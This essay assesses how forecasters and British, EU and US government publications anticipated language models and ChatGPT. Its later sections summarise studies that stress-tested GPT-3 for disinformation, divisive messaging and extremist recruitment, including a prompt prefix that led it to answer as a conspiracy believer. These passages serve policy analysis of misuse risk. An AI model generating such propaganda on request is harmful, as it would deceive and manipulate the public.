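The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), run by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, mainly asked when machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts emailed about 4,270 researchers who had published papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and received 738 responses, a rate of 17 per cent, between 12 June and 3 August 2022. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 50 per cent chance by 2059, a date it later corrected to 2060.

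The same question in 2016 had produced a date of 2061, so the forecast moved by only one year during the six years that brought GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling laws. The two groups of respondents were mostly different people, though, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counts only 45 who took part both times.

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers from six publication venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 50 per cent date was now 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the survey fourteen months before. The date for a similar question, about when machines could do every occupation, moved from 2164 to 2116.

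Dates this far off are uncertain and vary with the wording of the question. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. But even 34 years is less than the 2022 survey's figure of 37, which combined both kinds of question, so the wording cannot explain the whole shift.

ChatGPT may not explain the whole shift. GPT-4, a much stronger model, also came out between the surveys, so researchers had new capabilities to take into account as well as a famous product. AI Impacts also told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so their answers were not meant to reflect surprise at adoption, although Grace and colleagues suspect that some people who answered the question about occupations may have thought about adoption anyway.

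The survey also asked about 32 narrower tasks, whose expected dates moved earlier by only one year on average. One was to write a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* complained that ChatGPT had achieved within months several tasks that the 2022 respondents had put about five years away. It is debatable whether the essay is one of them, since a teacher who marked two of ChatGPT's history essays gave them 9 out of 20 or less. But AI Impacts counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could manage it within a year of deciding to try. By that standard the essay was at least close to feasible in mid-2022, when OpenAI had already finished the main training of ChatGPT's underlying model.

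### A tournament that closed a month before ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting world events. They forecast and argued over four stages, and earned rewards for accuracy and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts. They could revise their answers until 31 October, thirty days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

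By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
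| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less surprised, but they had still thought the outcomes unlikely. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, so general pessimism about technology does not explain the surprise. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50.

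Superforecasters seem to have started with less information than the experts. In the first stage, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that the MATH score would be above 55 per cent in 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50 per cent. An official reading these first answers would have had an outdated picture of AI. Steinhardt thinks some superforecasters may have run out of time, and that the experts may have known about Minerva when they answered. Later in the tournament, after the superforecasters and experts had exchanged arguments, the superforecasters gave much higher figures.

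The groups also misjudged how fast spending would grow. Forecasters can use the scaling laws to predict what a given amount of computing power will achieve, but they still have to guess how much developers will spend. In *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, superforecasters expect spending to grow by 6 to 11 per cent a year, whereas the research group Epoch estimated 34 to 91 per cent. The experts' range, 6 to 20 per cent, was not much better. Tenfold growth in spending would take at least 22 years at the superforecasters' rates and between three and a half and eight at Epoch's. A forecaster could therefore accept the scaling laws completely and still expect slow progress.

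Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had paid for AI forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus, cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions whose answers were known. The analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress too soon. Governments therefore could not simply have assumed that forecasters were always too cautious and adjusted for it.

### Whether maths scores say anything about a chatbot

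In December 2022 people used ChatGPT for letters, jokes and homework, and few used it for competition mathematics, so a forecaster could have misjudged progress on MATH and still predicted everything that mattered to the public. This objection applies most strongly to the most dramatic result, Minerva's jump to 50 per cent. Google had given Minerva extra training on some 26 billion word fragments of mathematical text, so its score is weak evidence of how well an ordinary language model would write a letter.

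MMLU is a better guide because its questions cover subjects from high school to professional training, and the gains on it came mainly from better general-purpose models. A program that improves on MMLU is likely to become more useful to a student or an office worker. The forecasters' error on MMLU was smaller, about ten points in one year, but it is harder to dismiss.

The forecasting errors on MATH and MMLU are good evidence that specialists underestimated the pace of progress, but much weaker evidence that ChatGPT itself would have surprised them. Neither test measures whether an untrained person can get a good answer by asking plainly, which was InstructGPT's main advantage over GPT-3. Even someone who had predicted both scores exactly would not have known from them that a pleasant, obedient chatbot was coming.

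### Forecasts of use

Most of these questions were not about public use. Hypermind's covered test scores and computing power, and AI Impacts asked its respondents to leave adoption out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, did write about use in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario from August 2021 that extrapolated from GPT-3. In the scenario, companies tune large models for conversation in 2022, and the resulting chatbots are fun but erratic and not much use for anything important. In 2023 the hype is enormous and investors pour money into start-ups. By 2026 hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly, mostly for help with everyday tasks, and many treat them as friends.

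Most of Kokotajlo's predictions came true, some of them early. By August 2024, OpenAI was reporting 200 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. He underrated how useful the first popular chatbot would be, but he expected mass use and predicted its date to within a few years. His success shows that a careful reader of the public evidence could have made these predictions, but not that a government should have listened to him, because in 2021 nothing distinguished his blog post from other people's scenarios.

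After the release, forecasters began to predict use and revenue as well as test scores, so their errors on each can be compared. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares many of these forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
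| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90bn by end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |

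On this evidence, forecasts of capability were further off than forecasts of use when both errors are measured in time. Revenue passed the superforecasters' figure about five months early. Scores on FrontierMath came close to Todd's 2030 forecast more than three years early, and the mathematical problem was solved about 28 years before the researchers' median forecast. Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel on both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, so the typical forecaster missed by more.

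There are exceptions on both sides. Todd's own revenue forecast, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) slightly overestimated technical progress and greatly underestimated customer demand. By Todd's account, events overall have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as its scenario described, but it gave the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

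Practice has improved forecasts less than one might hope. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives forecasts made in spring 2026 of the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. The medians were between 3 and 3.5 hours. Todd reports that a model had already reached three hours in April. In his comparison, the heads of AI companies came closest to the truth, though they were a little too optimistic. He suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. A minister in 2022 would have had good reason to discount their predictions, since they had products to sell.

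The comparison does not automatically apply to 2021, because people who forecast revenue in 2025 could extrapolate from more than two years of ChatGPT's sales and user numbers. Before ChatGPT's release, the nearest equivalent was OpenAI's count of the words GPT-3 produced for other companies' applications. That count showed growing demand from developers but did not directly measure how the public would respond to a free chatbot.

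## What government foresight publications said before ChatGPT

The forecasters who misjudged test scores had a list of questions to answer. Officials who write about the future for governments choose their own subjects, so we should first check whether they mentioned language models at all.

Five documents from Washington, Brussels and London give a partial answer. The earliest is *Global Trends 2040*, a long-range outlook published in March 2021 by the National Intelligence Council, which does long-term analysis for the American intelligence agencies. It covers AI in the chapter *Technology*. The European Commission's *2021 Strategic Foresight Report* (2021) and the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), a ten-year plan, followed in September 2021. Two more British papers appeared on 18 July 2022. The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2022), better known by its subtitle, the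 AI Action Plan, updated the strategy, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022).

Only the first two are strictly foresight reports. The British papers set policy, but one contains a promise to start horizon scanning for AI safety, and another describes language models more fully than either foresight report. None of the five is evidence about Singapore, Canada or Japan, whose governments have their own foresight programmes. The table shows the answers to the four questions for each document.

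| Document | Language models or machine-written text? | Better models expected from scale? | Ordinary people using them, and when? | Decision on language models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Trends 2040*, technology chapter, March 2021 | No, only "synthetic media" and deepfakes (faked video) | No, though more data and computing power help AI in general | AI in almost every part of life by 2040, without mention of language models | None; the council does not advocate policy |
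| *Strategic Foresight Report*, passages on technology and AI, September 2021 | No, only disinformation from "new tools" | No | Companies and public authorities use more AI, no date | None |
| *National AI Strategy*, September 2021 | "Language modelling", once | No, though computing power drives AI in general | Organisations adopt AI over ten years | None, but a promise of horizon scanning for AI safety within six months |
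| AI Action Plan, July 2022 | No | No, though a review of computing needs had begun | Firms and public bodies | None aimed at them, but a proposed copyright change would help their developers |
| Regulation paper, July 2022 | Yes, naming GPT-3, Chinchilla and LaMDA | No forecast | Customers of firms that build on the models, no date | Draft principles for all AI, without legal force |

### Global Trends 2040 on AI

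The National Intelligence Council wrote, under the heading "Artificial Intelligence Becoming Mainstream", that AI would benefit almost every aspect of life by 2040. Its examples were healthcare, transport, personalised education, software for everyday tasks and crop yields. It also discussed jobs, data, privacy, ethics and war. Everyday software and personalised education could be read to include chatbots, but both categories are broad enough to include many other programs, such as better spreadsheets.

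The chapter also has a chart of AI's development from 1970 to 2060. On it, the National Intelligence Council gave examples of narrow AI, which can "perform one specific task": aircraft autopilots, antilock brakes, email spam filters, voice recognition, facial recognition and autonomous vehicles. Beyond them is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed human intelligence, with a note that its "emergence and capability are unclear". GPT-3, which was ten months old when the chapter appeared, has no obvious place on the chart. It could translate, add and write news items, so it was not a tool for one task, but it was far from matching a person's understanding.

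The council came closest to discussing machine-written text in three remarks about false media. It said companies would have "video manipulation, or deep fakes" for marketing or for pushing a narrative. It also said "real-time, manufactured, or synthetic media" could destabilise societies on a scale that "dwarfs current disinformation challenges", and "manufactured or AI targeted messaging such as deep fakes" could inflame social tensions. Taken literally, "synthetic media" and "messaging" include text, but the only examples are faked video. OpenAI had warned about machine-written news and spam two years earlier, and readers could already hardly tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones. A government acting on the council's warning would have paid for ways to detect fake video, which don't help teachers identify machine-written essays.

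The council did better on adoption, though only in general terms. It wrote that the time from a technology's development to its retirement was shrinking from decades to years, and sometimes less. Adoption might outpace ethics and regulation, and cause lasting social anxiety and political division. That description fits 2023 fairly well, but it also fits social media and drones, and a minister could not have learned from it which technology to prepare for. The council was more specific about where surprises would come from. It wrote that states were sponsoring regional alternatives to Silicon Valley, which raised the risk of novel applications from "unexpected locations", but ChatGPT came from San Francisco.

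### Whether a twenty-year outlook can be excused

Defenders of the report can point to its *Foreword*, where the National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group, which was responsible for the report, wrote that its goal was not "to offer a specific prediction of the world in 2040". The group said it had concentrated on trends that would last for decades, so it covered near-term issues less. It also expected the future to unfold in ways it had not foreseen.

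The chapter names kinds of technology in some detail, though nobody could reasonably expect a report about 2040 to name a product such as ChatGPT, or even GPT-3, or to give a date for one. For biotechnology, the council printed a table of ten applications, including bioprinted tissue, the genetic modification of embryos and the storage of data in DNA, with a benefit and a risk for each. A mention of programs that write fluent text would have been no more specific than these. The council also gave near-term numbers, passing on an estimate that the number of connected objects would grow from 10 billion in 2018 to 64 billion by 2025.

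The long horizon makes the omission harder to excuse, because a machine's command of language was likely to matter more to schools, offices and propagandists in 2040 than in 2021. According to its foreword, the report also had a more immediate purpose. The council publishes *Global Trends* every four years to give policymakers a framework early in each administration. The administration that received this edition was still in office when ChatGPT appeared, and the next edition was not due until 2025.

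The council chose demographics, the environment, economics and technology as its four "structural forces" partly because it thought it could make projections about them with reasonable confidence. But the technology chapter begins with a warning that timelines are uncertain and that the path from basic science to a transformative application is hard to see.

Still, one missing line is weak evidence. If the council had printed a table of AI applications like the one for biotechnology, and listed machine-written text with one benefit and one risk, it would have mentioned the subject without saying how important it was.

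### The European Commission's report

The European Commission looked even further ahead, to 2050. It drew on a literature review, consultations with member states, scenarios and a Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. The Commission then identified ten areas in which the EU should strengthen its freedom to act. The third was data management, AI and "cutting edge technologies", so the Commission did give priority to AI in general.

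The publication discussed AI for use by industry and the state. It predicted that companies and public authorities would adopt more data analytics, connected devices and AI, and that advanced analytics could detect illnesses early, warn of crises and spot military activity at long range. It rated Europe's AI abilities as similar to Japan's and behind those of the United States and China. It raised concerns about the supply of computer chips and the amount of European data stored on foreign companies' servers. It estimated that there could be 200 billion connected devices by 2030 but gave no estimate of how many people would use AI. On disinformation, it predicted that "new tools and online platforms" would drive a new type of information warfare, but did not name the tools.

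Language models would have supported the Commission's concern that Europeans depended on digital services from outside the EU, and ChatGPT soon became one such service. The Commission had also proposed a law on AI five months earlier.

The two foresight reports were not independent, so the fact that both leave out the same subject is weak evidence that it was hard to see. The Commission cited *Global Trends 2040* and noted that the council had consulted the EU's own foresight network. The council acknowledged conversations with foresight practitioners in Europe and Asia. Units that read and consult each other may well end up with similar lists of subjects.

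Neither report explains its omissions. A plausible cause is that both arrange AI by field of use, such as transport, health and war, which leaves no heading for a program that can write about anything.

### The British strategy

The British government was more imaginative about the distant future. It wrote that AI might be "one of the most important innovations in human history", and it undertook to take seriously the long-term risk from AGI whose aims did not match those of people. It noted that since the 1950s the promised breakthroughs had always been "about 20 years away", but it still expected AI to cause difficulties long before any system was fully general. It wrote of "more general AI" as well as AGI, a category that the American chart lacked and that included GPT-3, though it gave no example.

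The strategy mentions language models once, in a list of the past decade's advances, as "routine deployment of vision, speech, and language modelling in the real world". This makes language modelling sound like settled technology, similar to the spam filters and navigation apps that the strategy gives as everyday examples of AI. The strategy then anticipates "equally transformative breakthroughs" over the coming decade, without predicting where they will occur. It never mentions GPT-3, an American model, but devotes a box to AlphaFold, a British program for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind had announced the AlphaFold breakthrough in November 2020, six months after GPT-3 appeared.

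The document linked to better information than it used. To support Britain's ranking for research citations, it linked to Stanford's AI Index for 2021, which discussed GPT-3 and the surprising effect of scale. Its passage on computing power linked to an OpenAI post called "AI and compute" and described access to computing power as "a dominant trend in AI breakthroughs of the past decade". That was half of the scaling argument, but the document did not apply it to language. Someone can cite a report for one statistic without reading the rest, so information can reach a government without reaching the people who could use it.

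The press had given GPT-3 more attention. MIT Technology Review put it on its list of ten breakthrough technologies for 2021, published a month before *Global Trends 2040* and seven months before the British strategy. The same list included data trusts, a legal arrangement in which trustees manage data on other people's behalf. The British strategy discussed data trusts several times and mentioned £1 million for international research on them. A magazine has an easier job than a ministry, because it can pick whatever is new and faces no consequences if an entry proves unimportant. But the comparison makes it hard to argue that GPT-3 was too obscure for a government paper in September 2021.

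### What the strategy assumed about uptake

The government worried that too few organisations were adopting AI, the opposite of its worry in 2023. It cited a survey in which 27 per cent of British organisations had put AI into their business processes, 38 per cent were planning or piloting it, and 33 per cent had not adopted it and had no plans to. To encourage adoption, the Office for AI, the government's AI policy team, would publish research on what makes organisations adopt AI and help launch a programme for industries that used little of it.

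All of these measures concerned organisations that decide to introduce AI. The government saw a need for non-technical employees to understand AI and proposed courses for them, but it did not raise the possibility that they would start using a free program before their employers had made any decision about AI. For children, it planned to teach AI concepts in computing lessons and interest more of them in AI careers, but it did not mention pupils using AI to do homework for other subjects.

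This is direct evidence of what one government expected about uptake, whether or not the drafters had heard of GPT-3. They thought of AI as something that spreads slowly, through purchasing decisions, and needs a push. That was a reasonable view of the AI on sale in 2021, which a firm usually had to integrate with its own data and systems, but it fit poorly with ChatGPT, which anyone could use through a website.

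One British policy bore directly on language models, though the national AI strategy does not make the connection. The Intellectual Property Office planned to consult on how far copyright should protect creative works made by AI, and on making it easier to use copyright material to develop AI. By July 2022, according to the AI Action Plan, the government had proposed changes to copyright law that would make it easier to analyse material for machine learning. Language models are trained on large quantities of such material. At least one part of the government had evidently considered both the material used to train AI and the creative work AI would produce, while the national strategy contained only one passing reference to language models.

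### The promise of horizon scanning

The strategy's summary of actions includes creating horizon-scanning functions within six months to make the government more aware of AI safety. On that schedule, they would have started work by March 2022, the month DeepMind published its Chinchilla results.

The commitment was already vaguer in the body of the strategy. The chapter on governing AI ends with a list of ten actions that does not include horizon scanning. The closest is an undertaking, with no deadline, to "coordinate cross-government processes" to assess long-term safety and risks. The strategy does add that the government needed a "more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI".

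The Action Plan of July 2022 was the first official account of progress on the strategy. It covers visas, scholarships, a crop map made from satellite data and a tax department's AI strategy, but has no entry for horizon scanning. Tom Whittaker, who reviewed it for the law firm Burges Salmon, thought a lot had happened but found it hard to match the results to the actions in the strategy.

The government returned to the promise after ChatGPT's release. On 20 February 2023, seventeen months after the strategy, the minister Paul Scully (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied to a parliamentary question about the safety of human-level AI. He wrote that the government's approach to regulation would "look for ways to ensure effective horizon scanning". The government was still preparing a white paper on AI regulation, which it had first promised for early 2022 and then for later that year.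 The white paper had come out by June 2023, when a ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks parliamentary business, described its proposal for a central horizon-scanning function. On 19 September 2023, a written statement to the UK Parliament announced that the department now had a central function to identify, measure and monitor AI risks. The government had planned to do this in six months, but it took two years.

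In February 2023 the minister wrote about looking for ways to provide the promised function, which strongly suggests that it was not yet running. Despite this gap in the Action Plan, some people in Whitehall may have been watching AI, since officials can follow a subject without a formal unit and intelligence agencies do not publish what they read.

It is harder to say whether the unit would have helped if it had been set up on time. Its subject was AI safety, so it would probably have noticed Chinchilla and might have tested InstructGPT. It would have had less reason to ask what would happen if a company released such a model to the public for free. The promise was a step towards preventing surprise at capabilities, but the unit would have helped with adoption and salience only if its scanners had interpreted their job broadly.

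### GPT-3 in a footnote

On the day it released the Action Plan, which contained nothing about language models, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport also published a regulation paper that described them accurately. The department wanted existing regulators to apply a common set of principles to AI in their own fields. Its two examples of why AI raised new problems were the self-driving car and a language model that produces text or images.

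The department explained that such models have many parameters, often derived from public internet data, and can create stories and detailed pictures from a short prompt, with "next to no detailed instruction or ongoing oversight from the user". A footnote defines a large language model and gives GPT-3, Chinchilla and Google's LaMDA as examples. Chinchilla had come out only four months earlier, which suggests that someone in the department was following the research closely.

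The paper also describes an imaginary start-up that has built a platform on a large language model to handle sales, customer service and advice. The company hopes to expand into legal, financial and perhaps even medical advice, but it is holding back from investing because it cannot tell what the rules will be. The department proposed clearer guidance from regulators. As in the strategy, it was concerned that businesses might adopt AI too slowly.

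The answer to the first question is a clear yes, four months before ChatGPT. On the second, the department wrote that the technology's "depth of capability" was "expanding at pace" but made no forecast about language models. On the third, it imagined companies using a model to serve their customers, and gave no sign of expecting millions of people to use the model directly. The regulatory problems it listed for language models were leaks of private information from the training data, offensive output and bias. It left out fluent but false output, which OpenAI had already measured in InstructGPT and which would matter a good deal to anyone taking medical advice from the start-up.

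The fourth answer is weak because, although it was a decision about AI regulation, it would not have required anyone to do anything about language models. The department proposed principles without legal force, saw no need for legislation at that stage, and told regulators to focus on real risks rather than hypothetical ones.

Of the five documents, only this one comes close to the pattern the uptake claim requires, with officials knowing what the models can do but not expecting the public to rush to them. It deserves limited weight because the paper is about how to regulate, and there was no particular reason for it to include an estimate of how many people would use a chatbot. Leaving the subject out is weaker evidence that adoption surprised officials than a low estimate would have been.

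The paper does show that the knowledge had reached ministerial level, since Nadine Dorries, the secretary of state, signed the foreword and presented the paper to Parliament. Michelle Donelan took over the department that September. By November 2023 she was in charge of the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In her introduction to its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), she called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and wrote that people were "surprised by rapid and unexpected progress" in a technology of their own making.

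That is the clearest statement of capability surprise from any minister in these documents. Donelan was also making the case for an institute whose mission was to "minimise surprise" from advances in AI, which gave her a reason to stress how sudden the progress had been. It may still have been an honest account of how things looked to a minister. The department she took over in September 2022 had named three of the leading language models only two months earlier, but in footnote 44 of a paper about regulators.

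## What specialist advisers told governments about machine-written text

Governments relied on outsiders as well as their own staff to follow AI. By the time the British regulation paper mentioned GPT-3 in a footnote, researchers outside government had spent months testing the model and had published their findings for policymakers. Most of them wanted to know how much it would help propagandists.

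### The Georgetown study

The most thorough test came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. OpenAI gave Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova free access to GPT-3, and CSET published their results in May 2021 as *Truth, Lies, and Automation*. They modeled a disinformation campaign on Russia's Internet Research Agency, the "troll farm" that interfered in the 2016 American presidential election. The agency employed hundreds of people and ran much like a marketing start-up, with performance targets and staff reviews. The researchers tried GPT-3 on six tasks that such campaigns commonly involve.

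| Task | What GPT-3 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Write many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excelled with little human help |
| Elaboration | Turn a headline into a medium-length story | Did well, and more consistently after extra training |
| Manipulation | Rewrite a news article from a different viewpoint | Did reasonably well, in a small test |
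| Seeding | Invent conspiracy stories in the style of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement | Copied the style easily; effect on followers unknown |
| Wedging | Write divisive messages for members of a particular race or religion | With a human's help, credible messages within minutes, some of them racist |
| Persuasion | Change readers' minds on foreign policy | With a human's help, changed some survey answers |

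For the harder tasks the researchers used what they called a human-machine team. A person wrote the prompt, GPT-3 returned a batch of drafts, and the person picked the best or rewrote the prompt and tried again. They needed a person because GPT-3 made silly mistakes, especially in longer texts. Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* cites a machine-written news story about a protest in Washington that referred to "Mayor Trump". Once the researchers had checked the story for such errors, most of their colleagues had difficulty telling whether a person had written it.

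The persuasion task included a survey of 1,171 Americans, who read short messages about sanctions on China or the withdrawal of American troops from Afghanistan. GPT-3 wrote the messages and the researchers selected them. Dunhill (2021) reported in *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input, And People* that respondents found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of the time when they already agreed with them.

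The most striking result was on China, where the share of respondents who opposed sanctions doubled after they had read five messages, according to CSET's summary. At a later event the researchers gave a smaller figure, saying that readers were 50 per cent more likely than a control group to oppose sanctions. The two figures must come from different comparisons, but either would be a large effect for five short messages. Musser warned that nobody knew how long the effect would last. People who fill in a survey straight after reading one side of an argument have had no time to forget it or to hear the other side.

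The warning about persuasion has held up fairly well. Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, published a brief on a later experiment that compared GPT-3's writing with real propaganda. The experimenters collected articles from covert campaigns that probably originated in Russia or Iran. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the original article's main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate. GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as the real ones. The experiment used the 2020 version of GPT-3, which existed more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

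### What the Georgetown group recommended

A government that wanted to use GPT-3 for disinformation would need access to the system, capable operators, and enough computing power and technical skill to run it. Global Government Forum's *AI could scale up disinformation campaigns, researchers warn* (2021) reported these requirements to civil servants eight days after the study came out. The researchers thought China and Russia could meet them all, and could almost certainly train such a model themselves. In Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), Buchanan said open-source versions would likely "eventually emerge", and the article noted that researchers at Huawei, the Chinese technology company, had already built a Chinese-language equivalent and planned to give it away.

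The researchers advised governments and companies to go after the fake social media accounts that spread propaganda, rather than concentrate on working out who or what had written it. GPT-3's writing was too much like a person's for that, but propagandists still needed accounts to spread their messages, and GPT-3 did not supply them.

The study's advice is sensible for dealing with propaganda but doesn't help schools. A pupil who hands in a machine-written essay does so under her own name, so the teacher has to decide who wrote it, which the researchers thought hopeless. The study did contain the relevant fact about capability, since a program that can turn a headline into a story can probably turn an essay title into an essay. A minister who read it in 2021 would have learned that machines could write passable and persuasive prose, but would have had to work out the implications for schools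 alone.

It is hard to know how many ministers or senior officials read it, but the researchers were close to government. According to CSET's *Can AI Write Disinformation*, Sedova had advised an American senator, Maggie Hassan, and drafted legislation while working with the Senate's homeland security committee. Officials who relied on the press got a more confused picture. The Next Web's *GPT-3’s ability to ‘write disinformation’ is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) complained that journalists were mistaking what the technology might do for what it did. Dunhill described GPT-3 as open-source and freely available, when OpenAI was still vetting its users. This mistake could have misled anyone trying to foresee the rush of December 2022, because it suggested that the public already had the technology and was making little use of it.

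### Extremists with a text generator

Before the Georgetown researchers tested GPT-3 for misuse, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) had examined whether it could help violent extremists to recruit, in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*. They worked at a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California, and OpenAI gave them access to the model under a programme for academics.

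McGuffie and Newhouse's centre had already used GPT-2 to generate extremist text in 2019. Researchers there had to train the model for 10 to 12 hours on the manifestos of white supremacist killers, and afterwards everything it wrote sounded like a manifesto. GPT-3 needed no extra training. When McGuffie and Newhouse asked it about QAnon, it gave neutral and mostly factual answers. When they put three questions with conspiratorial answers at the top of the prompt and asked again, it answered as a believer would. It could also write forum threads with several participants and produce Russian text from English instructions. They printed the first or second output for each prompt to avoid showing only the best results.

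McGuffie and Newhouse came close to describing what made ChatGPT popular. They pointed out that people with access to a model hosted on somebody else's computers no longer needed technical knowledge to steer it, because they could do so with a few lines of ordinary text. OpenAI later offered the public the same arrangement, with a model that was even easier to instruct. But McGuffie and Newhouse were thinking of extremists using an unregulated copy of GPT-3. They urged governments to invest as soon as possible in public policy, social norms and education to prepare for "an influx of machine-generated disinformation and propaganda". That kind of education would have usefully taught people to distrust what they read online, but it would not have prepared teachers for pupils who used a chatbot to write their schoolwork.

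### Congress, a commission and Europol

Official security bodies approached the subject in the same way. In June 2019, OpenAI testified to Congress at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on deepfakes. The committee's members were mainly worried about faked videos of politicians before the 2020 election.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, delivered its final report in March 2021. The commission listed machine-written text, along with faked images, sound and video, among the tools a hostile state could use to manipulate Americans, but most of its recommendations were about defence, computer chips, skilled workers and competition with China.

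Europol, the EU's police agency, helped write a survey of criminal uses of AI in November 2020 and published a report on deepfakes in April 2022. Its report on ChatGPT and other large language models came out in March 2023, when criminals could already use them as easily as anyone else.

### The AI Council's memo

Britain's AI Council, a standing committee of academics and business people, advised ministers on the subject. Its members included executives from DeepMind and Microsoft's research laboratory. The council set out its view of language models in a three-page draft memo headed "December 2022", *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022).

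The Council wanted the government to build a "national and sovereign" capability in language models. It argued that American and Chinese companies were so far ahead that Britain risked "handing the keys" to a strategically important technology to foreign firms, and that the gap would widen. Most kinds of AI can be developed in many places at once, but large language models need money, computing power and experts in one place. British academics lacked the computing power, and start-ups lacked long-term investors. The Council therefore suggested that the public sector become an early customer, to give British companies a reason to develop the technology.

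The memo's account of the models' capability is well informed. The Council called their accuracy and convincingness a "gear-change", and expected performance to improve considerably in coming years because of the scale of investment. Its answer to the first two of the four questions is yes.

The Council also thought hostile states were probably already using language models to spread disinformation, to talk to British and allied personnel in chat rooms and to deliver malicious software. It expected further threats within two to five years, when a model might search software for weaknesses and write programs to exploit them on the spot, or identify undercover agents from traces on the web. It gave no date for when the general public would use language models.

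It did discuss everyday use, however, and in more detail than the security researchers had. Under the heading "widespread adoption", it described how language models might serve as personal tutors for pupils, summarise patients' records for doctors, and help people find their way through government websites. It warned that the models could give false information and that users might mistake them for people. This is the clearest exception to the advisers' focus on hostile actors.

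Still, the Council imagined that the state would organise adoption. Schools, hospitals and departments would buy systems, preferably British ones, and offer them to the public. It hoped that the tutors would give pupils "accurate answers" and did not mention that pupils might have AI write their homework. It asked the government to prepare to buy systems when the public was already using ChatGPT.

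### When the Council wrote it

The Council's advice would be foresight only if it was written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It mentioned a meeting in January 2023 as still to come, which fits a date in either October or late December. The only system it named was GPT-3. It said that users could hold a dialogue with a model and get novel answers, which describes ChatGPT but also Google's LaMDA.

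Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning and a member of the Council, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in September 2023 that he had first tried to advise the government in this area "way back" in September (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He gave no year but presumably meant 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release.

The AI Council met on 27 September 2022, with Lawrence and a DeepMind executive present. Officials briefed members on the regulation plans the government had published in July, and members discussed regulators' powers, bias, skills and research funding (AI Council, 2022). The minutes do not mention language models, but they are short. Somebody may have raised the subject without it being recorded, or Lawrence may have given his advice elsewhere. Still, there is no sign that the Council as a body thought it urgent that autumn.

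Most likely, some members had been pressing the point since before the release and the Council wrote it down just afterwards. If so, the memo is decent evidence of what British specialists knew about the models in 2022. But it does little to show that anyone warned ministers before ChatGPT, because its heading dates even the draft to after the release.

### What ministers did with it

The memo seems to have reached a minister. ML@CL, Lawrence's research group at Cambridge, lists a December 2022 letter to the science minister that called for an action plan on language models, and the Council itself later referred to its December text as a "ministerial briefing". In March 2023 the government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the broader class of AI that includes language models. This was close to what the Council had asked for, and the Council welcomed it. The timing is consistent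 with the memo having had some influence, but by March ministers would have known that language models mattered without it.

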